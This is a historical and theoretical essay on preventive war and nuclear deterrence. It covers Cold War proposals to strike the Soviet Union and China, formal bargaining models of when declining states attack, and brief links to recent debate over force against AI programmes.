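# Preventive strikes and nuclear deterrence: Cold War proposals to attack the Soviet Union and China, and what they imply for AI programmes

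## Preventive war, pre-emption and deterrence: the basic terms

Between 1945 and 1969, American and Soviet officials several times considered attacking a rival before it could build nuclear weapons, or before it could build many of them. The Americans considered attacking the Soviet Union and later China, and the Soviets considered attacking China. Neither government went ahead. Both relied on deterrence, which means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. The terms used in this debate are older than nuclear weapons, and politicians have often used them loosely. They are topical again because some writers proposed in 2025 and 2026 that states use sabotage or military force against rival artificial intelligence (AI) programmes.

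A remark by President John F. Kennedy is a good test of these terms. In August 1964, less than a year after Kennedy's death, William Foster, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told an interviewer that the president used to "think out loud" about China's nuclear plants. Foster recalled him saying that it wouldn't be too hard to get "an anonymous airplane to go over there, take out the Chinese facilities", that the Chinese had only a couple of them, and that perhaps the Soviet Union could do it instead. Burr and Richelson (2000) open their history of the episode, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, with the remark. It is one man's recollection, and McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, later described such conversations as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But declassified files show that officials did more than talk. Unredacted's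 *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a meeting at which Foster himself spoke of an "accidental drop" on the plants.

What kind of act would that flight have been?

### Imminence and target

Most cases can be classified by whether the attacker believes the other side is about to attack, and by whether the target is a whole state, its armed forces, or a weapons programme.

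Pre-emption is an attack that a state launches because it believes the other side is about to attack. *Striking First* (2006), a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose clients include the US Air Force, explains the motive as a belief that it is better to strike first than to be struck first. The Pentagon's definition is stricter and requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". The RAND analysts thought this too narrow for most purposes outside the law, and they seem right, because a government that attacks on a shaky or mistaken belief that the enemy is about to attack still has a pre-emptive motive.

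A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even though the rival is not about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later". He writes that leaders who pre-empt do not want a war but think they have no choice, whereas leaders who choose preventive war want to fight soon because they fear a later war on worse terms. Under the Pentagon's definition of preventive war, the attacker believes that conflict is inevitable, but *Striking First* points out that a state may attack merely because a hostile neighbour *might* use a weapon that it does not yet have.

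When leaders consider a pre-emptive attack, the weapons that matter already exist, and the hard part is telling whether the rival's visible preparations mean an assault or a bluff. Leaders considering a preventive attack instead have to forecast what the rival will possess years ahead, and they can get this badly wrong. In 1914, German leaders thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat, and they overestimated how fast its economy was growing.

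A preventive strike has the same motive as a preventive war, but it is a limited attack meant to destroy or delay a rival's programme before it produces a usable weapon. Levy treats acquiring a first nuclear weapon as the clearest example of a threshold that tempts states into such attacks. He adds that a strike the attacker intends to be limited can grow into all-out war if the victim hits back.

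A "first strike" is a nuclear attack that opens a war, usually aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. Unlike "pre-emption" and "preventive war", the term does not imply a motive. A government might launch a first strike to pre-empt an attack or to start a preventive war.

A coercive threat, finally, uses the prospect of force to change what the other side does. In January 1963 the diplomat Averell Harriman suggested to Kennedy that the United States and the Soviet Union could together compel China to stop its nuclear work, by threatening to destroy the plants if they had to. The targets were the same as in Kennedy's musing, but under Harriman's scheme they would not be attacked if China gave in. Theorists call this kind of threat compellence because it is meant to make the other side change its behaviour, whereas deterrence is meant only to keep it from acting. The distinction is blurry.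 As a footnote in *Striking First* concedes, compelling an enemy to stop something already under way can equally well be called deterring it from continuing.

Kennedy's airplane would have carried out a preventive strike under these definitions. China had no bomb in 1963, nobody in Washington was expecting a Chinese attack on the United States, and the target was a handful of plants. Levy lists covert action among the alternatives to preventive war, as a different means to the same aim, but bombing from an unmarked aircraft is still a military attack, whomever the Chinese would blame for it. The lack of markings also rules out coercion, since nobody can give in to a demand from an unknown sender.

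Four other cases show how far the two questions reach.

In June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt and then Syria to avert a joint assault that it expected from its neighbours, and wrecked the Arab air forces. This was pre-emption against armed forces, and the RAND analysts call it arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war in a century.

The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war against a whole state. Washington and London called it "pre-emption", although Iraq was not poised to attack anyone. Governments have a reason to call preventive attacks pre-emptive, because international law accepts a truly pre-emptive attack as self-defence and usually does not accept a preventive one.

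Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was a preventive strike on a programme. It had some of the urgency of pre-emption, because Israeli leaders believed they could remove a distant danger only by acting at once. *Striking First* therefore lists Osirak as a borderline case, along with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But by the test of imminence the raid was preventive, because the deadline came from the progress of the Iraqi project and not from any Iraqi plan of attack.

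Pearl Harbor is harder to classify. Japan struck the American fleet in December 1941 with no American attack in sight, and Levy counts the decision as preventive, taken by leaders who foresaw their country's decline. The RAND analysts exclude it from their subject. They argue that Japan wanted to cripple American power in the Pacific so that it could conquer Southeast Asia undisturbed and use the region's oil to continue its war in China. On that reading, the attack was opportunistic aggression. Both accounts fit the facts. The timing and target of an attack do not reveal whether the attacker is protecting itself or preparing for a conquest, and a state can easily believe it is protecting itself when it is preparing for a conquest.

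### The two routes to a bomb

An attacker targeting a nuclear programme has to know which buildings matter, and that depends on whether the rival makes its explosive material by enriching uranium or by producing plutonium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope U-235, and a uranium bomb needs material that is 90 per cent U-235 or more. In a gaseous diffusion plant, such as the one China began building at Lanzhou in 1958, compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers. Each stage raises the share of U-235 very slightly, so the plant needs thousands of stages. To produce plutonium, a reactor bombards uranium with neutrons and turns some of it into plutonium, which a chemical plant then separates from the used fuel. China broke ground for a plutonium reactor at Jiuquan in February 1960.

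A first-generation bomb needs much less plutonium than enriched uranium, and every earlier nuclear power had started with plutonium, so American intelligence presumed that China would do the same. Burr and Richelson show that this presumption misled it. In 1963 analysts thought there was a plutonium reactor at Baotou, but there was none. Officials at Foster's agency estimated that the Lanzhou plant had room for about 1,800 compressor stages, too few for weapons-grade uranium, which required about 4,000. Lanzhou was actually months away from producing enough enriched uranium for a bomb, while the real plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was years from operating. China's first bomb, on 16 October 1964, used enriched uranium. A bombing plan based on the American estimates might well have given priority to the wrong plant.

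### Deterrence and surviving forces

Once the rival has usable bombs, the attacker must also consider retaliation. Deterrence by punishment threatens to hurt the attacker so badly that no gain could be worth it, while deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. A country can pursue both, and in the early Cold War cost strongly influenced the balance between them. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the British Chiefs of Staff arguing in 1952 that the threat of nuclear retaliation should replace expensive conventional forces as the main deterrent to the Soviet Union. President Dwight Eisenhower adopted a similar policy in October 1953. Soviet air defences, which Moscow strengthened against an American atomic air offensive, were a form of denial.

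Threatening punishment is cheaper than denial, but the other side has to believe the threat. Eisenhower's critics said that his policy would force the United States to respond to limited aggression by either doing nothing or starting a general war. Denial is easier to believe, since defenders already in place will presumably defend themselves.

Planners also had to decide whether to target the enemy's weapons, an approach called counterforce, or its cities. Early American plans targeted cities, but in May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. By 1960, according to Holloway, each side expected a nuclear war to open with an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, which were the most urgent targets, and on its command centres, industry and transport.

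Counterforce targeting, which aims at the enemy's weapons, suits a first strike because bombers destroyed on the runway cannot retaliate. Cities are the natural target for the side that retaliates, because they cannot be hidden or dispersed and a few surviving weapons are enough to destroy them. Winston Churchill wrote to Eisenhower in March 1954 that he had heard four or five of the newest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million people in London.

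A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike and could still reach their targets in retaliation. Deterrence by punishment depends on this force, and the total number of warheads is a poor guide to its size. For most of the Cold War the United States kept about thirty per cent of its bombers on alert. Norris and Cochran (1997) explain in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* that it loaded them heavily to get as many weapons as possible into the air before an attack could destroy them on the ground. The Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert, trusting that it would have time to launch or disperse them. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union might have lost much of its strategic force in the 1950s if it had not struck first, which gave both sides a reason to act quickly in a crisis. Even so, neither believed that it could strike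 first and escape retaliation.

### First tests and arsenals

The table lists the first test by each of the five early nuclear powers, with the American and Soviet stockpiles in the same year. It also includes three other years that matter for the proposals to attack the Soviet Union and China.

| Date | First test by | US warheads | Soviet warheads (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | United States | 2 | none |
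| 29 August 1949 | Soviet Union | 170 | 1 |
| October 1952 | Britain | 841 | 50 |
| 1954 | – | 1,703 | 150 |
| February 1960 | France | 18,638 | 1,605 |
| 1963 | – | 28,133 | 4,238 |
| 16 October 1964 | China | 29,463 | 5,221 |
| 1969 | – | 27,552 | about 1,350, long-range only |

The American figures are official. They come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) for the years up to 1960, and from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) for later years. The Soviet figures up to 1964 are outside estimates, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP reproduces in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. They are reliable only to an order of magnitude. The Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces, and Norris and Cochran warn that American agencies often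 disagreed in their own estimates. Unofficial counts can be quite inaccurate even for the United States. The CNDP table lists 235 American warheads in 1949, while the official figure is 170.

The Soviet figure for 1969 is a Pentagon estimate of strategic warheads, those on long-range missiles and bombers. It is lower because the earlier totals also include shorter-range weapons, not because Soviet forces shrank in the 1960s. The comparable American figure is 4,200.

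By these counts, the American lead was 170 to 1 in 1949, about 11 to 1 in 1954 and under 7 to 1 in 1963. The ratio overstates the Soviet position, because the Soviet Union built medium-range bombers and missiles first and could hit Europe long before it could do much damage to the United States. In 1962 it had only 36 intercontinental missiles and 72 submarine-based missiles.

A first test did not give a country an arsenal. After its first test in August 1949, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December. China had a single warhead at the end of 1964. For some time after its first test, then, a new nuclear power has bombs but little or nothing that would survive an attack, and a stronger rival considering a strike can see that.

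## Why a state might attack a rival before it grows stronger

The weakness of a new nuclear power gives a stronger rival an opportunity to attack, but does not explain why the rival would take it. War is destructive, and two governments that could foresee how a war would end could agree on that outcome beforehand without fighting. The stronger one could demand a favourable settlement, so a decision to fight still needs explaining.

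### Promises that a rising state cannot keep

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon traced preventive war to a commitment problem: a rising state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength. It can promise, even sincerely, to keep its demands modest, but no court or police force can enforce that promise between states. Once the rising state is stronger, it will get more by asking for more. The declining state can foresee this and may therefore choose to attack first.

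Fearon illustrates the problem with the First World War. Russian leaders, fearing a preventive attack by Germany and Austria-Hungary, might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans. He argues that such a deal would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there without much risk, because Austria would have had to accept it. Russia would have been drawn into that policy whatever its original intentions.

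On this account, a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil.

The declining state also has a commitment problem. If it could convince its rival that it would fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to fight now. But it would expect to do worse in a later war, so the rival has reason to doubt the threat. Much of Cold War deterrence aimed to make such threats believable.

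This explanation of war works even when both sides know all the facts, whereas many others depend on bluff or misjudgement. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders did not know at first how much Hitler wanted and made larger and larger concessions to find out, but learning more did not bring a settlement closer. A few days before the war Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's demands in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

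### A condition for attacking

In a simplified version of Fearon's model, two states are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence. The stakes today are worth 1, and all later stakes together are worth V. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ now and a lower probability, p₂, later. War reduces its payoff by c, and the winner takes everything permanently.

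If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it today is everything now at stake, which is worth 1. Any further payment would have to come later, and by then the rival will concede only about as much as the declining state could win by fighting, which is p₂V. Waiting therefore brings at most 1 + p₂V. (In Fearon's own version it brings slightly less, because the stronger rival also exploits the declining state's wish to avoid the cost of a war.)

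War now brings p₁(1 + V) − c. The declining state attacks if that is more than it can get by waiting, which rearranges to:

(p₁ − p₂)V > (1 − p₁) + c

The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its odds of winning fall. The right side is the damage it would suffer by fighting now plus the risk of losing today's stakes, which the rival would have conceded to keep the peace.

A state might have a 90 per cent chance of winning now and a 50 per cent chance later, with later stakes worth five times today's. The left side is then 0.4 × 5, or 2.0. The state attacks if war costs 0.5, which makes the right side 0.6, but not if war costs 3, which makes it 3.1. The break-even cost is 1.9. A smaller shift in power or a less valuable future can also remove the incentive to attack, as the table shows.

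| Case (p₁ = 0.9 throughout) | p₂ | V | c | Loss from waiting | Price of war now | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap war | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | yes |
| Costly war | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | no |
| Small shift in power | 0.8 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | no |
| Less valuable future | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | no |

Even the less destructive war is wasteful. Attacking is worth 4.9 to the declining state (0.9 × 6, minus 0.5 in war losses), and it leaves the rising state with an expected 0.6 minus its own losses. Both would do better if the declining state took 5 of the total 6 and the rising state took 1. But under that deal, the rising state would have to accept 1 of the later 5 when it could expect to win 2.5, before losses, by fighting. Unless its losses would exceed 1.5, it will break the deal, and the declining state knows this in advance.

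When the rival is building a nuclear programme, p₂ is best read as the share of later disputes in which the declining state expects to get its way, because the two states may never fight the later war. The cost of war also changes over time, and it jumps once the rival has a second-strike force. A government that expects its costs to jump from 0.5 to 3 has to attack before the jump if it is going to attack at all.

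The model's results depend heavily on how it treats the cost of war. Fearon's original model has an endless series of periods, and δ is the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to the present one. If r₁ and r₂ are the *rising* state's chances of winning now and later, the declining state attacks when δr₂ − r₁ > c(1 − δ)². As δ approaches 1, the right side approaches zero, because the one-off cost of war, c, counts for very little against an endless future. That assumption is reasonable for a border war but not for a nuclear war.

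Powell instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of everything at stake. If both sides are patient, the declining state attacks when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. If war would destroy a tenth of the stakes, a fall of a little over 11 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy a third, the fall has to exceed 50 points. If it would destroy half or more, no fall is large enough, because a probability cannot drop by more than 100 points. A raid on a few isolated plants might well destroy less than half of the stakes, but an exchange of hydrogen bombs would probably destroy at least half.

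Powell also showed that preventive war is one instance of a more general problem, in which bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. This surplus is what remains to be shared after each side has taken what it could secure by fighting. The same condition applies to disputes over strategic ground such as the Golan Heights, where a concession today weakens the side that makes it and invites further demands. In his framework, promises lose their credibility when the shift is large and rapid, but a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate its rival in instalments.

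### Doubtful programmes, failed attacks and domestic politics

The condition assumes that the rival will grow stronger and that winning a war would settle the dispute. A government assessing a foreign nuclear programme cannot be sure of either, and may be as wrong as American analysts were about Baotou.

To include both doubts in the condition, let r be the chance that the programme would produce a weapon, and q the chance that an attack would stop it and so keep the odds at p₁. The left side becomes rq(p₁ − p₂)V. If each chance is one half, the state's loss from waiting in the case of a less damaging war falls from 2.0 to 0.5. This is less than the 0.6 it would lose by fighting, so it no longer attacks. A strike that only delays the programme is worth even less, because it protects only a few years of the later stakes.

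Uncertainty about whether a rival is arming can also lead a state to attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that governments choose to make, although theorists usually picture them as the result of economic growth, which nobody decides on. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. Its adversaries know this, and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is building anything.

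This is compatible with the arithmetic above. Doubt makes any particular attack less worthwhile, but it also weakens the threat that would otherwise deter the rival from starting a programme. A state with no programme can also be attacked. After invading Iraq in 2003, American and British forces found no active nuclear weapons programme.

The models also treat a state as a single decision-maker, although the people who decide on a war may not be the ones who suffer from it. In a variant by Powell, a ruling faction starts a war that harms the country as a whole, because victory would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. Levy describes a pressure against war, since leaders answer for a war they fight now but can leave the consequences of delay to their successors. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it very unlike politicians to gamble "at unlimited stakes" for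 a speculative gain far in the future.

Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argues that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states, but he thinks Schweller's claim goes too far. In his view, preventive motives played a large part in Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, which followed Egypt's purchase of Czech arms. The 2003 invasion of Iraq has made Schweller's claim harder to defend.

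### Decline as a cause of war

Dale Copeland's theory of preventive war, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), aims to explain the great wars of history rather than identify one motive among several. He argues that major wars typically begin with a dominant power that fears decline, whereas some other theorists blame rising challengers. In his account, the dominant power's leaders consider how likely their country is to decline, and how far, if they do nothing drastic. They also consider whether a harder policy could halt the decline, whether it might set off a major war by accident, and whether the rival would attack later if left alone. They then choose the policy that offers the best chance of survival. War is the most extreme option, and they may prefer an arms build-up or a confrontation.

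Copeland expects preventive war to be more likely when two powers dominate the world than when there are several. As Levy explains the reasoning, a declining state among several great powers can find allies more easily, and exhausting itself in a preventive war would leave it exposed to the others. The early Cold War should therefore have been especially dangerous, because there were two dominant powers and the American nuclear monopoly was bound to end. Yet the United States did not attack. Copeland's theory can account for this, because leaders who believe that rearmament will protect their position do not need a war. But the theory has so many variables that it is hard to predict which declining powers will fight.

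In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy treats prevention as a motive that connects a shift in power to the decision to fight, and objects to treating preventive war as a separate type of war. In a later article, he writes that he can think of no case in which the motive was sufficient by itself. It was not sufficient even in 1914. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growth made Berlin much readier to risk war, but adds that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

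Levy expects the motive for a preventive attack to be stronger when the shift in power looks permanent and when the rival seems likely to exploit its new strength. In the mid-1930s British leaders thought Germany's advantage would be temporary, and Levy considers this belief critical to their choice of appeasement. A rapid shift probably strengthens the motive too, because it leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach an accommodation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend this worry to sudden advances in AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. People also tend to take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which may add to the danger.

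### Why so few attacks on nuclear programmes?

States have seldom attacked a rival to stop it from getting its first nuclear weapon, even though the prospect of a sudden and lasting shift in power should make restraint very hard. Levy's examples of such attacks, which run only to 2011, include the Osirak raid of 1981 and Israel's bombing of a Syrian facility in 2007. He also includes the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi bomb as a main rationale for both. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. But nobody attacked any of the five early nuclear powers to stop its first test. In 1994 American officials debated a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities and did not carry one out.

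Governments may still have thought about preventive war often. The historian Marc Trachtenberg came to believe that the impulse towards it was much stronger in the Cold War than many scholars had realised, and gave up his own earlier view. In their reviews of his book *The Cold War and After*, Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012) praise his use of the evidence, though Richard Betts finds him a little too sympathetic to preventive war. Betts had earlier put its likelihood through most of the nuclear age at "close to zero". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Trachtenberg is describing what officials considered and Betts what they were likely to do.

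The condition may explain why so few of them acted. When the rival could hit back hard at the attacker or its allies, c was large, and when it could not, the shift was often small. Levy notes that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat to its position, and so has less incentive to attack. China's single warhead in 1964 made it harder to attack or coerce, but did not cut American odds from 90 per cent to 50. Israel in 1981, by contrast, was a small country facing a hostile government that could not easily retaliate.

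Preventive attacks could be rare because the threat of attack works. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that a state would not start a visible programme that invites preventive war, so successful threats would leave little trace in the record. This may explain why some states never tried to build a bomb. It does not explain why the Soviet Union and China went ahead while a far stronger adversary was watching. Either the United States never made the threat clear, or the Soviet and Chinese governments did not believe it.

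Bargains can also remove the reason to attack. In Fearon's model, the rising state may be better off giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, because doing so averts an attack. He compares this to the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to allow its rivals gains of their own. A verifiable limit on a nuclear programme would have the same effect by keeping p₂ close to p₁ without relying on promises about later behaviour, but inspectors would have to see enough to detect cheating.

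A declining state can help a rising rival to prove its good intentions. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, the declining state adopts limited containment, which gives a hostile rival less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation then becomes better evidence of benign aims, and the declining state can hold back from war even when the shift in power is large. This does not work if the declining state already knows that the rival's goals are incompatible with its own. That exception is serious in a rivalry like the Cold War, in which each side thought it already knew the other's aims.

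Arms and alliances can keep p₂ high even against such a rival, but they cost money every year. If waiting requires spending k on deterrence, k is added to the left side of the condition, and in the costly-war case above, any k over 1.1 would make attack the better choice. Powell finds this reasoning in President Eisenhower's 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower thought that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely might "drive us to war".

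## Proposals for preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–1954

Eisenhower wrote that letter near the end of a decade in which a number of Americans, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, asked whether the West should use its nuclear advantage before it disappeared. A few openly called for war, while others wanted to give Moscow an ultimatum and fight only if it refused. Military officers studied the question in secret, and some of their papers recommended less than later writers have supposed.

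| Date | Who | Proposal | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1947 | Bertrand Russell | War if Moscow refuses international control | Public ultimatum |
| January 1946 | Leslie Groves | Destroy an unfriendly state's bomb plants | Internal memorandum |
| December 1947 | Bikini test board | Strike before an enemy can | Internal study |
| May 1948 | Bertrand Russell | An ultimatum he expected Moscow to refuse | Private letter |
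| 1950 | John von Neumann | Bomb at once | Remark, printed in 1957 |
| August 1950 | Francis Matthews | Start a war "to compel cooperation for peace" | Public speech |
| September 1950 | Orvil Anderson | Bomb Soviet atomic sites | Press interview |
| 1953 | James Doolittle's panel | Terms within two years, or war | Internal ultimatum |
| 1953–1954 | Air Force and Joint Chiefs study groups | Decide on war before the Soviet Union catches up | Internal studies |

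### Groves and the military planners

The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of official papers, includes a January 1946 memorandum by Major General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American project that built the first atomic bombs. Groves argued that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country with which it had no firm alliance make or possess atomic weapons, and would destroy that country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. This would have been a preventive strike on a weapons programme, and he thought Americans were too idealistic to carry it out. He also saw little need for haste. According to OSTI's *International control*, a US government history, he contended in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to develop an atomic bomb, but it took four.

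An even earlier study dates from September 1945, just after Japan's surrender, when the Army Air Forces sent Groves an estimate of how many bombs they would need against Soviet cities. Groves replied in *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945) that the number was "excessive". The airmen were working out how large a stockpile to ask for and did not propose a war, though some writers cite the study as a plan of attack.

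Striking first was nevertheless a common theme in official writing. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces it to the belief that no defence could stop every bomber, so the safest course was to destroy them at their bases. In a 1947 report on the air war against Japan, Major General Orvil Anderson argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. On that definition, destroying the force would be self-defence. A board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, similarly wrote after studying the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence, and that the country must be ready to use them before an enemy could do significant damage.

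The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this change. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs and sent them to the White House, noting that so large a change was a political decision. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, explained that Congress would have to redefine aggression and make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. "Retaliation" is an odd word for a strike that comes before the attack, and Gentile reads it as a hedge. Forrestal left open whether the president would act on signs that enemy bombers were about to take off, which would be pre-emption, or on the mere existence of a Soviet bomb.

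Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had advised Compton's board, argued more bluntly for a preventive war with nuclear weapons in a classified memorandum of April 1948. President Harry Truman adopted none of these ideas. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The war plans of these years are easy to mistake for plans to start a war. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice et al., May 1949), an evaluation by military officers of the plan called Trojan, describes it as a plan for a war that Soviet aggression had forced on the United States. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) is therefore wrong to include Trojan, along with Broiler, among the secret Pentagon plans that it says featured surprise nuclear attacks out of the blue.

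### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

From 1945 to 1947 Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, proposed that the West demand that Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons, under some form of world government, and threaten war if it refused. Many people remember this ultimatum as a call for an atomic attack on the Soviet Union. In a private letter of September 1945 Russell wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to establish a world empire. The next month he argued in the magazine *Cavalcade* that war would be justified if the Soviet Union would not join a confederation, and that a pretext "would not be difficult to find". But he usually predicted that the threat would work. "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce," he told the Royal Empire Society in December 1947.

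Perkins distinguishes between an unconditional call for war, an ultimatum that its author expects to succeed, and one that he expects to fail. By his count, Russell made more than a dozen public statements on the subject between 1945 and 1948 and never called for war unconditionally. Russell became more pessimistic in 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan, an American scheme for international control of atomic energy. In March he still favoured the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether Moscow would comply. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," but he still endorsed the ultimatum.

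The best-known episode is a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Answering a question about Britain's chances in another war, he named three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear. Newspapers reported this as a call for immediate war. They neglected his condition, "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", and his advice in the talk itself to strengthen the Western alliance until Moscow saw that it could not win. More than fifty years later, Nigel Lawson, a former British chancellor who had heard the talk as a schoolboy, still remembered it as advocating a nuclear strike. When Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, pointed to the condition, Lawson replied that Russell had expected the Soviet policy to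 persist.

Russell's later accounts conflict. In a 1951 letter he acknowledged that he had once hoped threats would bring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954, and in 1959 Russell told a BBC interviewer that the charge was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He explained the earlier denial as a lapse of memory. Perkins finds this hard to believe, because the 1953 denial referred readers to the 1951 letter. Perkins also points out that Russell's autobiography misdescribes the Marseille letter as a threat that Russell had expected to succeed. He suspects that Russell confessed to the milder position to draw attention away from the harsher one.

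David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that Russell never publicly advocated preventive war, because he meant the threat of war to prevent war. The distinction is real, but it depends on what answer the person making the threat expects. Someone who issues an ultimatum expecting a refusal has more or less chosen war, and Russell did that at least once in private. Blitz also identifies a gap in Russell's reasoning. The American diplomat George Kennan had warned in 1947 that open threats could make it too damaging for the Kremlin to yield. Russell seems never to have answered him, although he was demanding that Moscow give up national control of its most important weapons.

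### Open calls for war in 1950

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on the bomb, reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union immediately, without an ultimatum. His best-known remark on the subject is: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces it through two later books to an article in *Life* magazine in February 1957, the month of von Neumann's death. The article was a journalist's report, published seven years after the date it gave for the remark, 1950. The exact words are therefore uncertain, but they fit his views, since he told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was violently anti-communist and more militaristic than most. By 1950, an attack could no longer have prevented the Soviet Union from getting the bomb.

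The words of Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, are better documented. At the Boston Navy Yard on 25 August 1950, two months into the Korean War, he said that the United States should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War*, published soon afterwards, quotes the phrase as "instituting ... a war of aggression for peace". That version seems to combine two parts of the speech, because Matthews also said that Americans would become the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech at once, but Matthews kept his post until the following year.

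General Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, often lectured there on the need to strike first. He told a reporter that, if ordered, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, removed him from the post for publicly challenging official policy. Anderson had described a counterforce attack on the Soviet arsenal, which was much narrower than Matthews's war to compel peace, but the press treated the two statements as one controversy. Bernard Brodie wrote to Anderson that nothing else could have presented his views to the nation as forcefully as his dismissal had.

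### The case for fighting early

The stronger argument behind these statements started from the idea that the American nuclear monopoly, and later the large American lead, was a "wasting asset". Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy American cities, the United States could not restore its old advantage by building more.

Advocates also pointed to the nature of the Soviet regime. Paul Nitze, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, summarised their view in NSC-68, the strategy paper that he and his colleagues sent to Truman in April 1950. They believed that Moscow was already at war with the free world and held back from all-out force only because it was not yet expedient. Such a government's promise of future restraint would be worthless, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. In a January 1951 memorandum to Truman, quoted in Ojserkis's *The United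 States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, Stuart Symington, the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, asked, "Who doubts any longer that the Soviets will attack when ready?" He expected them to control the world situation by 1953 at the latest.

Advocates argued that if war was coming anyway, it was better to fight it early. Russell thought that a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would end fairly quickly, while a later one would bring victory only after "frightful carnage". Anderson believed that most Soviet bombers would reach their targets, so a country that waited would have to absorb the first blow. Some advocates added that democracies could mobilise fully only in wartime, so a long armed peace would favour Moscow. Nitze and his colleagues called this a powerful argument in the light of history.

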